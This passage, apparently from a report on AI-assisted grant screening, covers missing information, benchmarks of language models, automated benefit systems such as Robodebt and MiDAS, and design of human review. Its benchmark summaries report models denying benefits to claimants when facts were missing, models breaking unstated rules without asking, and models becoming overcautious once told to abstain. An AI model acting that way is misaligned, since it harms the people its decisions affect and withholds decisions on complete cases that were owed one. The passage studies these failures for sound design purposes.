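Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes two thresholds for the probability that a patient is ill. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treats at once if it is above the upper one. It is worth getting more information first only if the probability falls between the two.

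For a funder, a question to the applicant takes the place of the test. Suppose 100 proposals lack the same piece of information, and 20 of them are worthy. As in the earlier cost rule for referrals, a wrongful rejection costs 20, a wrongful pass costs 2 and a human reading costs 1. If the funder has to decide without asking, it does best to pass all 100, at a cost of 160 for the 80 weak ones. If it asks, it might get these answers:

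| Answer | Proposals | Worthy | Decision | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 18 | Pass | 24 |
| Poor | 70 | 2 | Reject | 40 |

The total falls from 160 to 64, so each question saves 0.96, or nearly one human reading. A short email takes less work than that. Sending the proposals to a reader instead might not help much, because she would lack the same information.

Suppose instead that the answers predict merit less well, so that 12 of the 50 proposals with good answers are worthy, as are 8 of the 50 with poor answers. At these costs, passing a proposal with a 16% chance of being worthy is still better than rejecting it, so the funder would pass all 100 whatever the applicants replied, and asking the questions would waste everyone's time.

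Asking applicants for missing information takes their time and the funder's, and it can be unfair to those who met the deadline. The funder can limit the unfairness by asking the same question of every applicant whose outcome depends on the answer, giving them equal time to reply, and accepting only information that existed when the call closed. If an applicant doesn't reply, the information is still unknown, and penalising her for the silence is a judgement the facts may not support.

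### When silence is bad news

Reviewers often assume that an applicant who leaves something out has something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 when that inference is sound. Suppose ten applicants each have a pilot result, with quality ranging from 1 to 10 and no two alike, and can attach it without effort or expense. If reviewers treat a missing result as average, or 5.5, everyone with a 6 or more does better by attaching theirs. The other five average 3, so the applicants with a 4 or 5 now gain by attaching theirs too. The same reasoning then applies to the applicant with a 3, and then to the one with a 2, until only the applicant with a 1 leaves the result out.

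This works only if every applicant has results, knows that reviewers want them and can supply them easily, and if reviewers can trust what applicants attach. If there are also ten applicants who never ran a pilot but whose projects are just as good on average, applicants with results from 1 to 4 can stay silent and hope to pass for one of them. The projects of the 14 silent applicants then average about 4.6. Silence is still slightly bad news, but ten of the 14 have no results to withhold, so treating the whole group as 1s would be a serious mistake.

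Whole fields can lack data, as those ten do, because nobody has ever paid to collect it. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of news systems in a language with few speakers. They warn that missing data could matter more as AI makes polished writing a poorer guide to quality, because panels may then rely more on preliminary data and past delivery, which partly reflect who was funded before. They cite a 2018 study of early-career Dutch applicants who scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the difference.

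A panel can reasonably prefer a project that is more likely to work, and a project without a pilot is less certain. But a screen that gives zero points for a missing pilot wrongly treats uncertainty about the result as evidence that the result would have been poor. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. A funder that has such grants could offer them to applicants whose proposals are strong apart from the missing data.

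Funders can also change the form so that missing information is less ambiguous. Instead of providing an empty box for pilot results, they could have applicants choose between "attached", "exist but not attached", "no pilot yet" and "not applicable". An applicant with weak results could still lie, but she could no longer hide them by leaving the answer blank, and the options would remind anyone who forgot the attachment.

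### Whether language models notice gaps

A screening model can handle missing information properly only if it notices the gap. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding the missing lines and penalizes naming others. When three of the models had to find added lines instead, they scored at least 86 on code and over 99 on poems. Marking where each missing line had been raised scores by 36% on average. A funder can easily do the same by having its software print "no answer given" under an empty heading instead of dropping the heading.

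Newer models still detect omissions less reliably than other errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked models to check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the models scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a note left out a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. In an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of either.

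*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests that omissions are harder to catch than errors because a reviewer can see an error on the page, but must think of a missing item before she can question its absence. In the tests by Thorne and colleagues, the model clearly criticised 29% of the changes to budgets, many of which left an odd figure in the text, but only 8% of the changes to the team, which included removing key people and evidence of their skills. It also never noticed missing acronym definitions, although experienced human reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms even in the original proposals.

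A list should help if the difficulty is thinking of what should be there. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete ones. A single prompt telling the model to follow the same steps flagged 37% and 6%, respectively. Rewording the general question of whether anything was missing, or asking it several times, did not produce usable results. Funders are fairly well placed to use lists because their calls usually state the required documents and facts. Lists are less useful for finding gaps in an argument, such as a missing control experiment that only a specialist would expect.

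### Deciding without the facts

A model may detect that information is missing and still make a decision. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. For example, one question gives a medicine's dose per kilogram and asks how much a dog needs, but omits the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a firm answer even when their reasoning expressed doubt. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that more recent models declined only 19% to 41% of questions that lacked necessary information.

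The test closest to proposal screening concerns unemployment benefits in Colorado. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department to write 250 questions, 56% of which left out facts needed for a decision. Four AI systems had the relevant law and official guidance, but when facts were missing, they correctly withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of these cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant. It counted missing information against the claimant, as a reviewer might count a missing pilot study against a proposal.

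Telling the models to withhold a decision when facts were missing helped, but it made some of them too cautious. GPT-5.2 withheld a decision in 90% of the incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. For a funder, that would mean sending many more complete proposals to human reviewers.

Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into three steps. The first lists everything the law and guidance require. The second marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and quotes the passage that shows it is satisfied. The third checks this work and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. The system accepts what a claimant states unless something contradicts it, but treats anything unstated as unknown, not false. It was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Without a separate checking step, accuracy on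 incomplete cases fell to 70%.

The method suits eligibility rules for grants, which are also lists of conditions. It is less clear whether it would work for judging merit, because no official guide lists what makes an idea original. The researchers also created the gaps by removing facts outright, while real applications are more often vague or contradictory.

### Whether models ask, and what they ask

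A model that can tell a question is unclear may still answer it without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that most of the ten older models they tested recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge their clarity, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant background documents made them ask less often. A screening system should therefore check for missing information in a separate step before it asks the model for a score.

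How often models ask also varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that in workplace tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW* (2026) also found that GPT-5.2 asked the most. On the workplace tasks, however, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most from each question while asking in only 18% of its attempts.

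Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 computer tasks. They removed the goal, the background or the rules from each task, or made them ambiguous. With full instructions, the models finished 77% of the tasks. Without a clear statement of the goal, they finished 14%, so the failure was obvious. When the rules were missing, they still finished 78%, but every finished task broke a rule that the full instructions contained. A model can't be expected to follow a rule it has never seen, but these models could have asked what was off limits and seldom did. A funder that forgets to give its model one of the eligibility rules may likewise get confident decisions on every proposal, some of them wrong.

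How often the models asked for clarification also depended heavily on the software that connected them to their tools. Huang and colleagues used four such programs. With one of them, the models asked in 27% of the runs with missing information, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three.

Choosing a useful question is harder than deciding to ask one. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems that were each missing a fact and checked whether they asked for it. OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, asked for the right fact in more than 90% of school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems.

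In a recent test of AI models on medical diagnosis, asking for more information made little difference to accuracy. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, built 50 artificial patient records and showed models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a doctor. In 137 of the 200 cases, GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 did not all choose the same action. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had the full record.

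Qwen went on to give a diagnosis 68% of the time when it chose which fact to see, compared with 57% when the fact was picked at random, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that choosing the fact made its diagnoses more reliable, since 65% were right when it chose and 67% when it did not. Yang and Wu also compared this arrangement with one in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Letting Qwen ask for a fact or hand over the case avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses, but it also lost 43 of 105 correct ones.

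A funder can test its own system for these faults before using it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) recommends testing medical AI on made-up patients whose histories leave out facts that the testers know. For grants, staff could take complete proposals from past calls, remove one item at a time and see whether the system asks for it, refers the case to a person or just lowers the score. They should leave some proposals intact, because a system that asks for more information every time would otherwise get full marks.

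## How automated benefit systems have treated missing information

Benefit agencies counted missing facts against people long before a language model did so in the Colorado test. Australia assigned debts to people whose wage records had gaps, and Michigan made fraud findings against people who had not answered questionnaires. American states have ended millions of people's health insurance because a form did not come back.

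The software mostly followed fixed rules and did not learn from past cases. These systems are still relevant to AI screening because the harm came largely from how each agency decided to treat missing information, and a funder that sets up a language model has to make the same decision. With fixed rules, someone can find that decision in the code, but a language model may score one applicant lower for an empty box and not the next. Investigators could also count the mistakes in benefit decisions because a payslip shows what a person earned, whereas grant decisions mostly have no right answer to check against.

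### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia calculates many benefits from what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. When the tax office's figures did not match the income a person had reported, and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. It based the debt on the difference between that average and the reported income, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

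Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging her annual income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

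Averaging also understates her income for the first half of the year. That mistake doesn't reduce the bill, because she wasn't claiming anything then.

The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, as Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Students are especially likely to have misleading averages, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The scheme was therefore least accurate for the kind of people it was most likely to check. By the range test described earlier, an annual total of A$26,000 could not settle the woman's case, because it was consistent with her owing nothing.

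Before Robodebt, government officers looked into mismatches themselves and could get wage records from employers. Robodebt saved officers' time by having software send letters instead. Recipients then had to disprove the debts by finding payslips, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the government kept the averaged figure and claimed a debt it had never proved.

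Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

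The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. People could challenge their debts at tribunals, which could cancel a person's debt without stopping the software from producing more. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the method in these cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

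Robodebt complicates the case for oversight that tests the system as a whole, because outsiders found the fault but for about three years nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions. That body would need a way to make agencies act on its findings.

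### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived in time, it could record a finding of fraud without involving any staff.

A mismatch could mean that the claimant had lied, that she had misread the form or that her employer had made a mistake. An unanswered questionnaire does little to show which explanation is right. Fraud also depends on intent, and a wage record can show that a figure is wrong but not why.

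Many people probably never saw the questions. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, including some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. People who had long since gone back to work had little reason to check an old benefits account or tell the agency they had moved.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93% of them were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet gives 93% as the error rate for findings that no person had reviewed. The University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. If all these figures are right, at most 80% of the findings were wrong overall, so those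 that staff had reviewed must have been wrong less often.

The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals often overstate a system's error rate because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, but the state's own review found almost the same rate. The auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so some could not appeal in time.

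The agency added steep fines to the sums it demanded, and it seized property from people who had done nothing wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, after its Supreme Court ruled that the people suing could seek damages. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, and more than 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Bridge Michigan. Most of those wrongly accused were excluded. The settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first taken money after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022).

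### Medicaid and the unreturned form

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. States largely stopped removing people from it during the pandemic, and enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023, according to GAO's *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*. The states then had to recheck everyone's eligibility.

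The software was supposed to help people keep their coverage. Federal rules require a state to try to renew coverage using data it already has, such as wage records, before it asks the person for anything. If those data aren't enough to confirm eligibility, the state sends a form. A person who doesn't return it can lose coverage, even though the state has not found them ineligible.

States removed 31% of the people whose Medicaid eligibility they checked, and 69% of those removals were for paperwork reasons, according to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF counts over 25 million removals, so about 17 million people lost coverage without a finding that they no longer qualified. Some had probably ignored the form because they had found other insurance. Others had moved or misunderstood it. States could not tell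 from a missing form alone why someone had not returned it.

Automatic renewal helped. It accounted for 61% of the renewals, and those people did not have to return a form. States also contacted people more often and simplified their procedures, but KFF found that the share of removals made for paperwork reasons fell only from 74% in the first month to 66% in the twelfth.

Software can also leave out information that matters, as it did in Tennessee. In 2019 the state launched a system that checked automatically whether people could keep their coverage. According to WPLN's *Explained*, it did not take account of disability and other circumstances that would have qualified them, so it rejected people who were entitled to stay, even though no reply from them was missing. A screening model that never receives a proposal's letters of support would also miss relevant information.

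In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had wrongly ended people's coverage, sent inaccurate notices and made it hard to get a hearing. The case began before the pandemic removals. According to WKMS (2024), the judge wrote that the state "sat on its hands for months" before it fixed system-wide errors. Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees, adds that Tennessee had unwritten appeals policies that contradicted its written ones. Around 25 states use similar software from the consulting firm Deloitte, and WPLN cites an investigation that found the same kinds of problem there.

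### Checking who works

Under a 2025 law, many adults on Medicaid in most states will have to show, from January 2027, that they do 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activity, or that they have an income of at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. States must check this, but their records cover hours of activity less well than income. Parents of younger children, people with serious illnesses and several other groups are exempt.

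Under federal Medicaid rules, a state first checks its own data, then asks for documents, and accepts other information if the person cannot reasonably get them, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026). During 2027, a state may sometimes accept a statement signed under penalty of perjury. If the state still can't verify that someone qualifies, it sends a notice and allows 30 days for a response. After that, the person may lose coverage but can reapply at any time, according to the *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

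Nebraska started early, in May 2026. It expected to decide the cases of 60% to 72% of about 70,000 members from its own data, which would leave at least 20,000 people to ask for information, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Advisory Committee (MAC)* (2026). People who volunteer can sign a declaration, but workers whose jobs don't appear in the data have to produce documents that show their hours. A person with several casual jobs may therefore have to collect the most documents.

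Through August, Nebraska had rejected 557 applicants and removed 533 members under its new Medicaid work requirements, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of the members who lost coverage at renewal had failed to provide information the state requested. Another 4,434 applicants who did not get coverage were counted under "any other reason", which may include more paperwork failures.

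The state calls the launch very successful and says that 93% of existing members kept their coverage. Both sides can be right, because at these rates about 930 of every 1,000 members would keep coverage, and about 64 of the other 70 would lose it for not sending something in.

A hospital told Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer, that he was no longer insured, and a call centre said he had not met Nebraska's new Medicaid work requirement, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). He cancelled a scan and put off seeing a specialist. Nebraska uses medical records to exempt seriously ill people automatically, but this can only help people whose records reach the system in time and match its criteria. The governor had said the state would not hire extra staff for the new rules.

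Nebraska's Medicaid director calls appeals "the ultimate bellwether" and plans to judge the process largely by how many people file them, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). A surge in appeals would be a useful warning, but a low number would be weak reassurance, because someone who didn't open the first letter may not open the one that explains how to appeal. People who give up before applying won't appeal either. *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that an association of Nebraska health centres that usually enrols about 15 people a month enrolled none in May.

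Software can also require the wrong evidence after the law changes. The June 2026 federal rule exempted ill people only if their condition significantly limited their ability to work or do other qualifying activities. A court set that test aside in October. HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026) warns that some states may still apply the test because they had been preparing to use it.

In November, CMS urged states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. It also offered them a transition period until 30 June 2027, during which states that accept will run the checks but not remove anyone just for failing the work requirement. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that states have until 11 December to decide.

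This is close to the silent trial that "la Caixa" ran before it let its models remove proposals. States will learn much more from their own trials if they telephone a random sample of the people they would have removed and find out how many qualify, because a count of unanswered letters doesn't show that.

### Where the three systems differ

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency took a gap to mean | Average earnings in every fortnight | Possible or proven fraud | No proof of eligibility |
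| Who had to fill it | The recipient, with old payslips | The claimant, by answering questions | The state from its own data, then the enrollee |
| Whether a person looked first | Often not | Not in the group with a 93% error rate | Varies by state |
| How errors came to light | Academics, tribunals and a royal commission | Appeals, lawsuits and a state review | Published figures and lawsuits |

Medicaid has the best design of the three, because software can approve people from existing records and the state must ask people for information before removing them. Millions still lost coverage because of paperwork. Asking first protects people only if they receive the request, understand it and can get the evidence.

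A human check might not have been enough in Australia either. An officer who saw only the annual total and no payslips could have done little but guess. Before Robodebt, the officers on these cases were useful because they could get the missing wage records. A funder that refers incomplete proposals to its staff should likewise let them contact the applicant.

### When nobody answers

Agencies need to be able to act when a recipient doesn't reply. If benefits continued until recipients replied, anyone the government had overpaid could keep the money by ignoring its letters, and states would keep paying for people who had moved away. A research funder has even less room to wait, because it can't delay a whole call for proposals for one applicant who never answers.

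This justifies some responses to silence better than others. Stopping future payments is the easiest to defend, because the agency can restart them and pay what it missed. Demanding past payments back is harder to defend, since the agency should have evidence that the person owes something. A fraud finding needs evidence of intent, and silence is not evidence of intent. Removing someone from Medicaid is harsher than it looks next to these responses, because restoring McCreary's coverage would not give him back the month he lost with his specialist.

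Some safeguards cost little. An agency can search its own records before writing to anyone, and call or text if a letter gets no reply. It can record "no reply" separately from "does not qualify", so that the two aren't confused in later checks or in a model trained on the files. A member of staff should try to find the missing fact before the agency does anything that would be hard to undo.

An agency can also follow up with a sample of people who didn't answer, instead of assuming what their silence means. Suppose 200 applicants to a funder don't answer a question about eligibility. Staff telephone 30 of them at random, and 12 turn out to be eligible and still want the grant. About 68 of the other 170 are probably in the same position, so the funder should try harder to reach the 170 before closing their files. If only one of the 30 is eligible, it can close the remaining files with much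 less worry.

Even then, a few people will reply late for good reasons. Medicaid lets people reapply at any time, but a researcher may have to wait a year for the next call. A funder could reserve a few places in expert review for applicants who supply the missing fact within, say, two weeks of rejection, and could exclude incomplete applications from any limit on how often a researcher may apply.

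## What should happen once a case reaches a person

Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. It achieves little if the person who receives the case has no time to read it or cannot change the outcome. When an applicant supplies a missing fact two weeks late, for example, somebody needs the power to reopen her file. A funder therefore has to plan the whole path a case will take.

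### The path from referral to decision

Suppose an oceanographer proposes to measure currents under sea ice with sensors attached to seals. The funder's software estimates a 12% chance that the proposal is worthy, which is within the range that people review.

The file should show what triggered the referral, because different triggers call for different work. A missing budget page may need only an email, while a low score for an unusual method needs someone who understands the method.

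The recipient should be a named person who knows some marine science and can act on her own judgement. If she can only add a comment for her director, the director is making the decision, probably without reading the proposal. She should be able to question the applicant, consult a specialist or send the proposal to full review without needing permission. Rejecting it could require a colleague's agreement, since nobody later in the process will correct a wrongful rejection.

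The reviewer should get the proposal as the applicant submitted it, the criteria for the call, and the text that the software extracted, so she can check whether the software left out a chart. To limit automation bias, she should read the proposal and record a provisional pass or fail before she sees the AI's score.

She also needs a deadline and enough working hours to meet it. If she hasn't opened the file after three days, it should go to a deputy, so that the oceanographer doesn't lose her chance because someone is on holiday.

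The reader then records a reason, whether or not she agrees with the software. The reason should be specific enough for a colleague to check, such as "The sensors will fall off before the ice forms (page 7)" rather than "Not competitive."

The funder also has to decide what happens to a case if nobody acts by the deadline. If late cases are rejected, staff can clear a backlog by doing nothing, and applicants suffer for it. If late cases go to full review, the funder pays for the extra reviews and has a reason to fix the delay. With the costs used earlier (20 for a wrongful rejection, 2 for a wrongful pass), passing the oceanographer unread costs 1.76 on average, compared with 2.40 for rejecting her.

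Finally, somebody who can change the software needs to see the results of human review. If the software marks down 40 marine science proposals, readers send 30 of them on to expert reviewers, and the reviewers rate most of those 30 fundable, the funder should suspend automatic rejections in marine science. It should also reopen the automatic rejections it has already made in that field during the same call, because correcting the software helps only future applicants.

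### When more information will not settle it

The reader may be unsure about the seals because she doesn't know how long the sensors stay attached. A marine biologist could tell her, and the case might then be easy. Other cases stay hard even when everyone has the facts. Two historians may agree that a plan to transcribe parish registers is sound and still disagree about whether transcription is research worth paying for. A third historian would break the tie, but the result would depend on which historian the funder happened to pick.

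A funder can tell uncertain cases from contentious ones by asking each reviewer what fact would change her mind. If a reviewer can name one, somebody should try to find out whether it's true. If none of them can, more reading won't give the funder a fair way to choose, so it needs to find one elsewhere.

Average scores hide this difference. A proposal scored 6, 6, 1 and 1 has the same average, 3.5, as one scored 4, 3, 4 and 3, but only the first divides people. Funders have tried several ways of deciding such cases, and each treats the two proposals differently.

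| Method | Scores of 6, 6, 1, 1 | Scores of 4, 3, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund averages of 4 and above | Rejected | Rejected |
| Panel discussion | Depends on who persuades whom | Probably little change |
| One reviewer may back a proposal alone | Probably funded | Probably rejected |
| Lottery among averages from 3 to 4 | Same chance as the other | Same chance as the other |

Panel discussion is the usual method. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels of experienced NIH reviewers and gave them the same applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with each other, but the four panels agreed less with one another, so an applicant's outcome still depended on which panel reviewed the application. Discussion can nevertheless help with uncertain cases, because a panel member may know the missing fact.

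The Danish Villum Foundation lets each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme back one application regardless of what the others think. Such a right has to be scarce, because a proposal is much more likely to win over one reviewer than a majority. If each of five reviewers independently has a 20% chance of loving a proposal, there is a 67% chance that at least one will love it, but only a 6% chance that at least three will. The name of any reviewer who uses the right should be recorded, since she could use it to help a friend.

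Individual discretion appears to change what gets funded. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors can depart from reviewers' scores. The directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. That suits an agency seeking risky ideas, though the study doesn't show that the chosen projects turned out better.

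Letting one reader save a proposal from rejection costs the funder much less at the screening stage than at the award stage, because the proposal gets a full review and not a grant. If ten readers each saved one proposal, the funder would need 30 more reviews, three for each. "la Caixa" already lets its readers save as many proposals as they like, and they do it so often that a limit might make them choose more carefully.

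A lottery makes sense when nobody can tell which proposals are better. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel first removes unsuitable applications. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63% of applicants who replied to a survey accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% accepted it and 37% opposed it. Winners liked the lottery more than losers did. Most applicants spent as long on their applications as before.

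The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels cannot separate applications close to the funding line. The British Academy has used a lottery for small grants since 2022, and has reported that the awards went to a more varied group of researchers and universities. This may be because panels had favoured familiar names, or because the mix of applicants changed.

If a funder wants bold research, letting one reviewer back a contentious proposal works better than a lottery. A lottery is fair, but it gives a proposal that two reviewers loved the same chance as one that nobody much objected to. A funder that mainly wants to treat similar applicants alike has more reason to use a lottery.

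### When too many cases arrive

Reviewing referred cases can take weeks of staff time. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and its software refers 41% of them to a person. At 20 minutes each, reading those 410 proposals would take about 137 hours, or nearly three and a half weeks of one person's full-time work. If two people read each proposal, it would take 273 hours in total.

If the funder has only one programme officer with 40 hours to spare, she has less than six minutes for each of the 410 proposals. She could read 120 of them properly, and the funder could send the other 290 to full review, which would take up to 870 extra reviews. Alternatively, the funder could find another 97 hours of staff time so that all 410 are read properly. It shouldn't give her all 410 in the 40 hours she has and describe each decision as human.

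In a programme that accepts applications all year, a small shortage of staff time turns into a long queue. If 30 cases arrive each week and staff can read 24, the backlog grows by six a week. After 20 weeks, 120 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait five weeks for a reader.

### Drafts that point to the evidence

Software might shorten each reading by showing people where to look. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a foundation's eight criteria for non-profit grants into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities. For each check, a language model records a judgement, the evidence for it and any gap. A reviewer can correct a piece of evidence or reject a claim without rewriting the whole draft. The system also records which documents the model received, so the reviewer can tell whether the model misread a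 letter or never received it.

The researchers tested it on 35 old applications. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its overall scores agreed with the original reviews at 0.29. After the foundation's reviewers looked at the drafts and scored each criterion again, agreement was 0.58.

Much of that rise may have come from reviewers shifting their assessments towards the drafts. Agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on the applicant's organisational capacity and from 0.03 to 0.46 on practical experience. On logical consistency, where the system had already agreed fairly well with the original reviewers, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.44. Reviewers may also have been more careful in the second round, because the foundation asked them to assess each criterion. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced reviewers, and propose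 measuring this by giving the drafts to only some reviewers, chosen at random.

The paper also reports that a simpler prompt agreed with the second round of scores at only 0.33. That comparison favours SAGE, because the reviewers had seen SAGE's drafts but not the simpler prompt's.

A language model compared 1,584 claims in the drafts with the reviewers' comments and found that the comments supported 51% of the claims, disputed 19% and did not address the rest. Each application had about 45 claims, eight of them disputed. Typical faults included wrong sums and conclusions that relied on documents the drafting model had never received. At 30 seconds a claim, checking them all would take nearly 23 minutes per application, longer than the reading the draft was meant to shorten. The study didn't measure reviewers' time.

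A tool at Purdue University in Indiana saved time, but it is hard to tell what was lost. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 scored about 1,200 students' statements for a summer research programme overnight for $25. Each score came with strengths, weaknesses and excerpts from the statement. The programme's coordinator went through the applicants from the highest score down and finished in about four hours, whereas recruiting and training a team of graders used to take weeks.

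The reviewer spent four hours on 1,200 applicants, an average of 12 seconds each. The statements ran from 500 to 2,000 words, so she cannot have read them all. She could check that an excerpt supported a score, which Aggarwal and colleagues consider the tool's most useful feature. But checking the model's excerpts won't reveal a good passage that the model missed.

The low scores most needed checking because they were the least dependable. The staff had tried three OpenAI models, and the models' scores differed by about two points or less on average for applicants with 13 or more points out of 18, but by four or more for applicants below ten points. The coordinator reached the low scores last. The team did not formally compare the models' scores with human scores, so nobody knows how many good students received low scores.

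Any funder would benefit from a scoring guide that lists things a reader can observe. The model did better when the staff replaced phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" in the old guide with observable criteria, such as whether the student had applied for competitive opportunities. A coordinator can also check that sort of claim quickly.

### Signing without reading

A person can sign off on a decision without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. When a claim didn't match the list, the software passed it to a company doctor, who could refuse a whole batch without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

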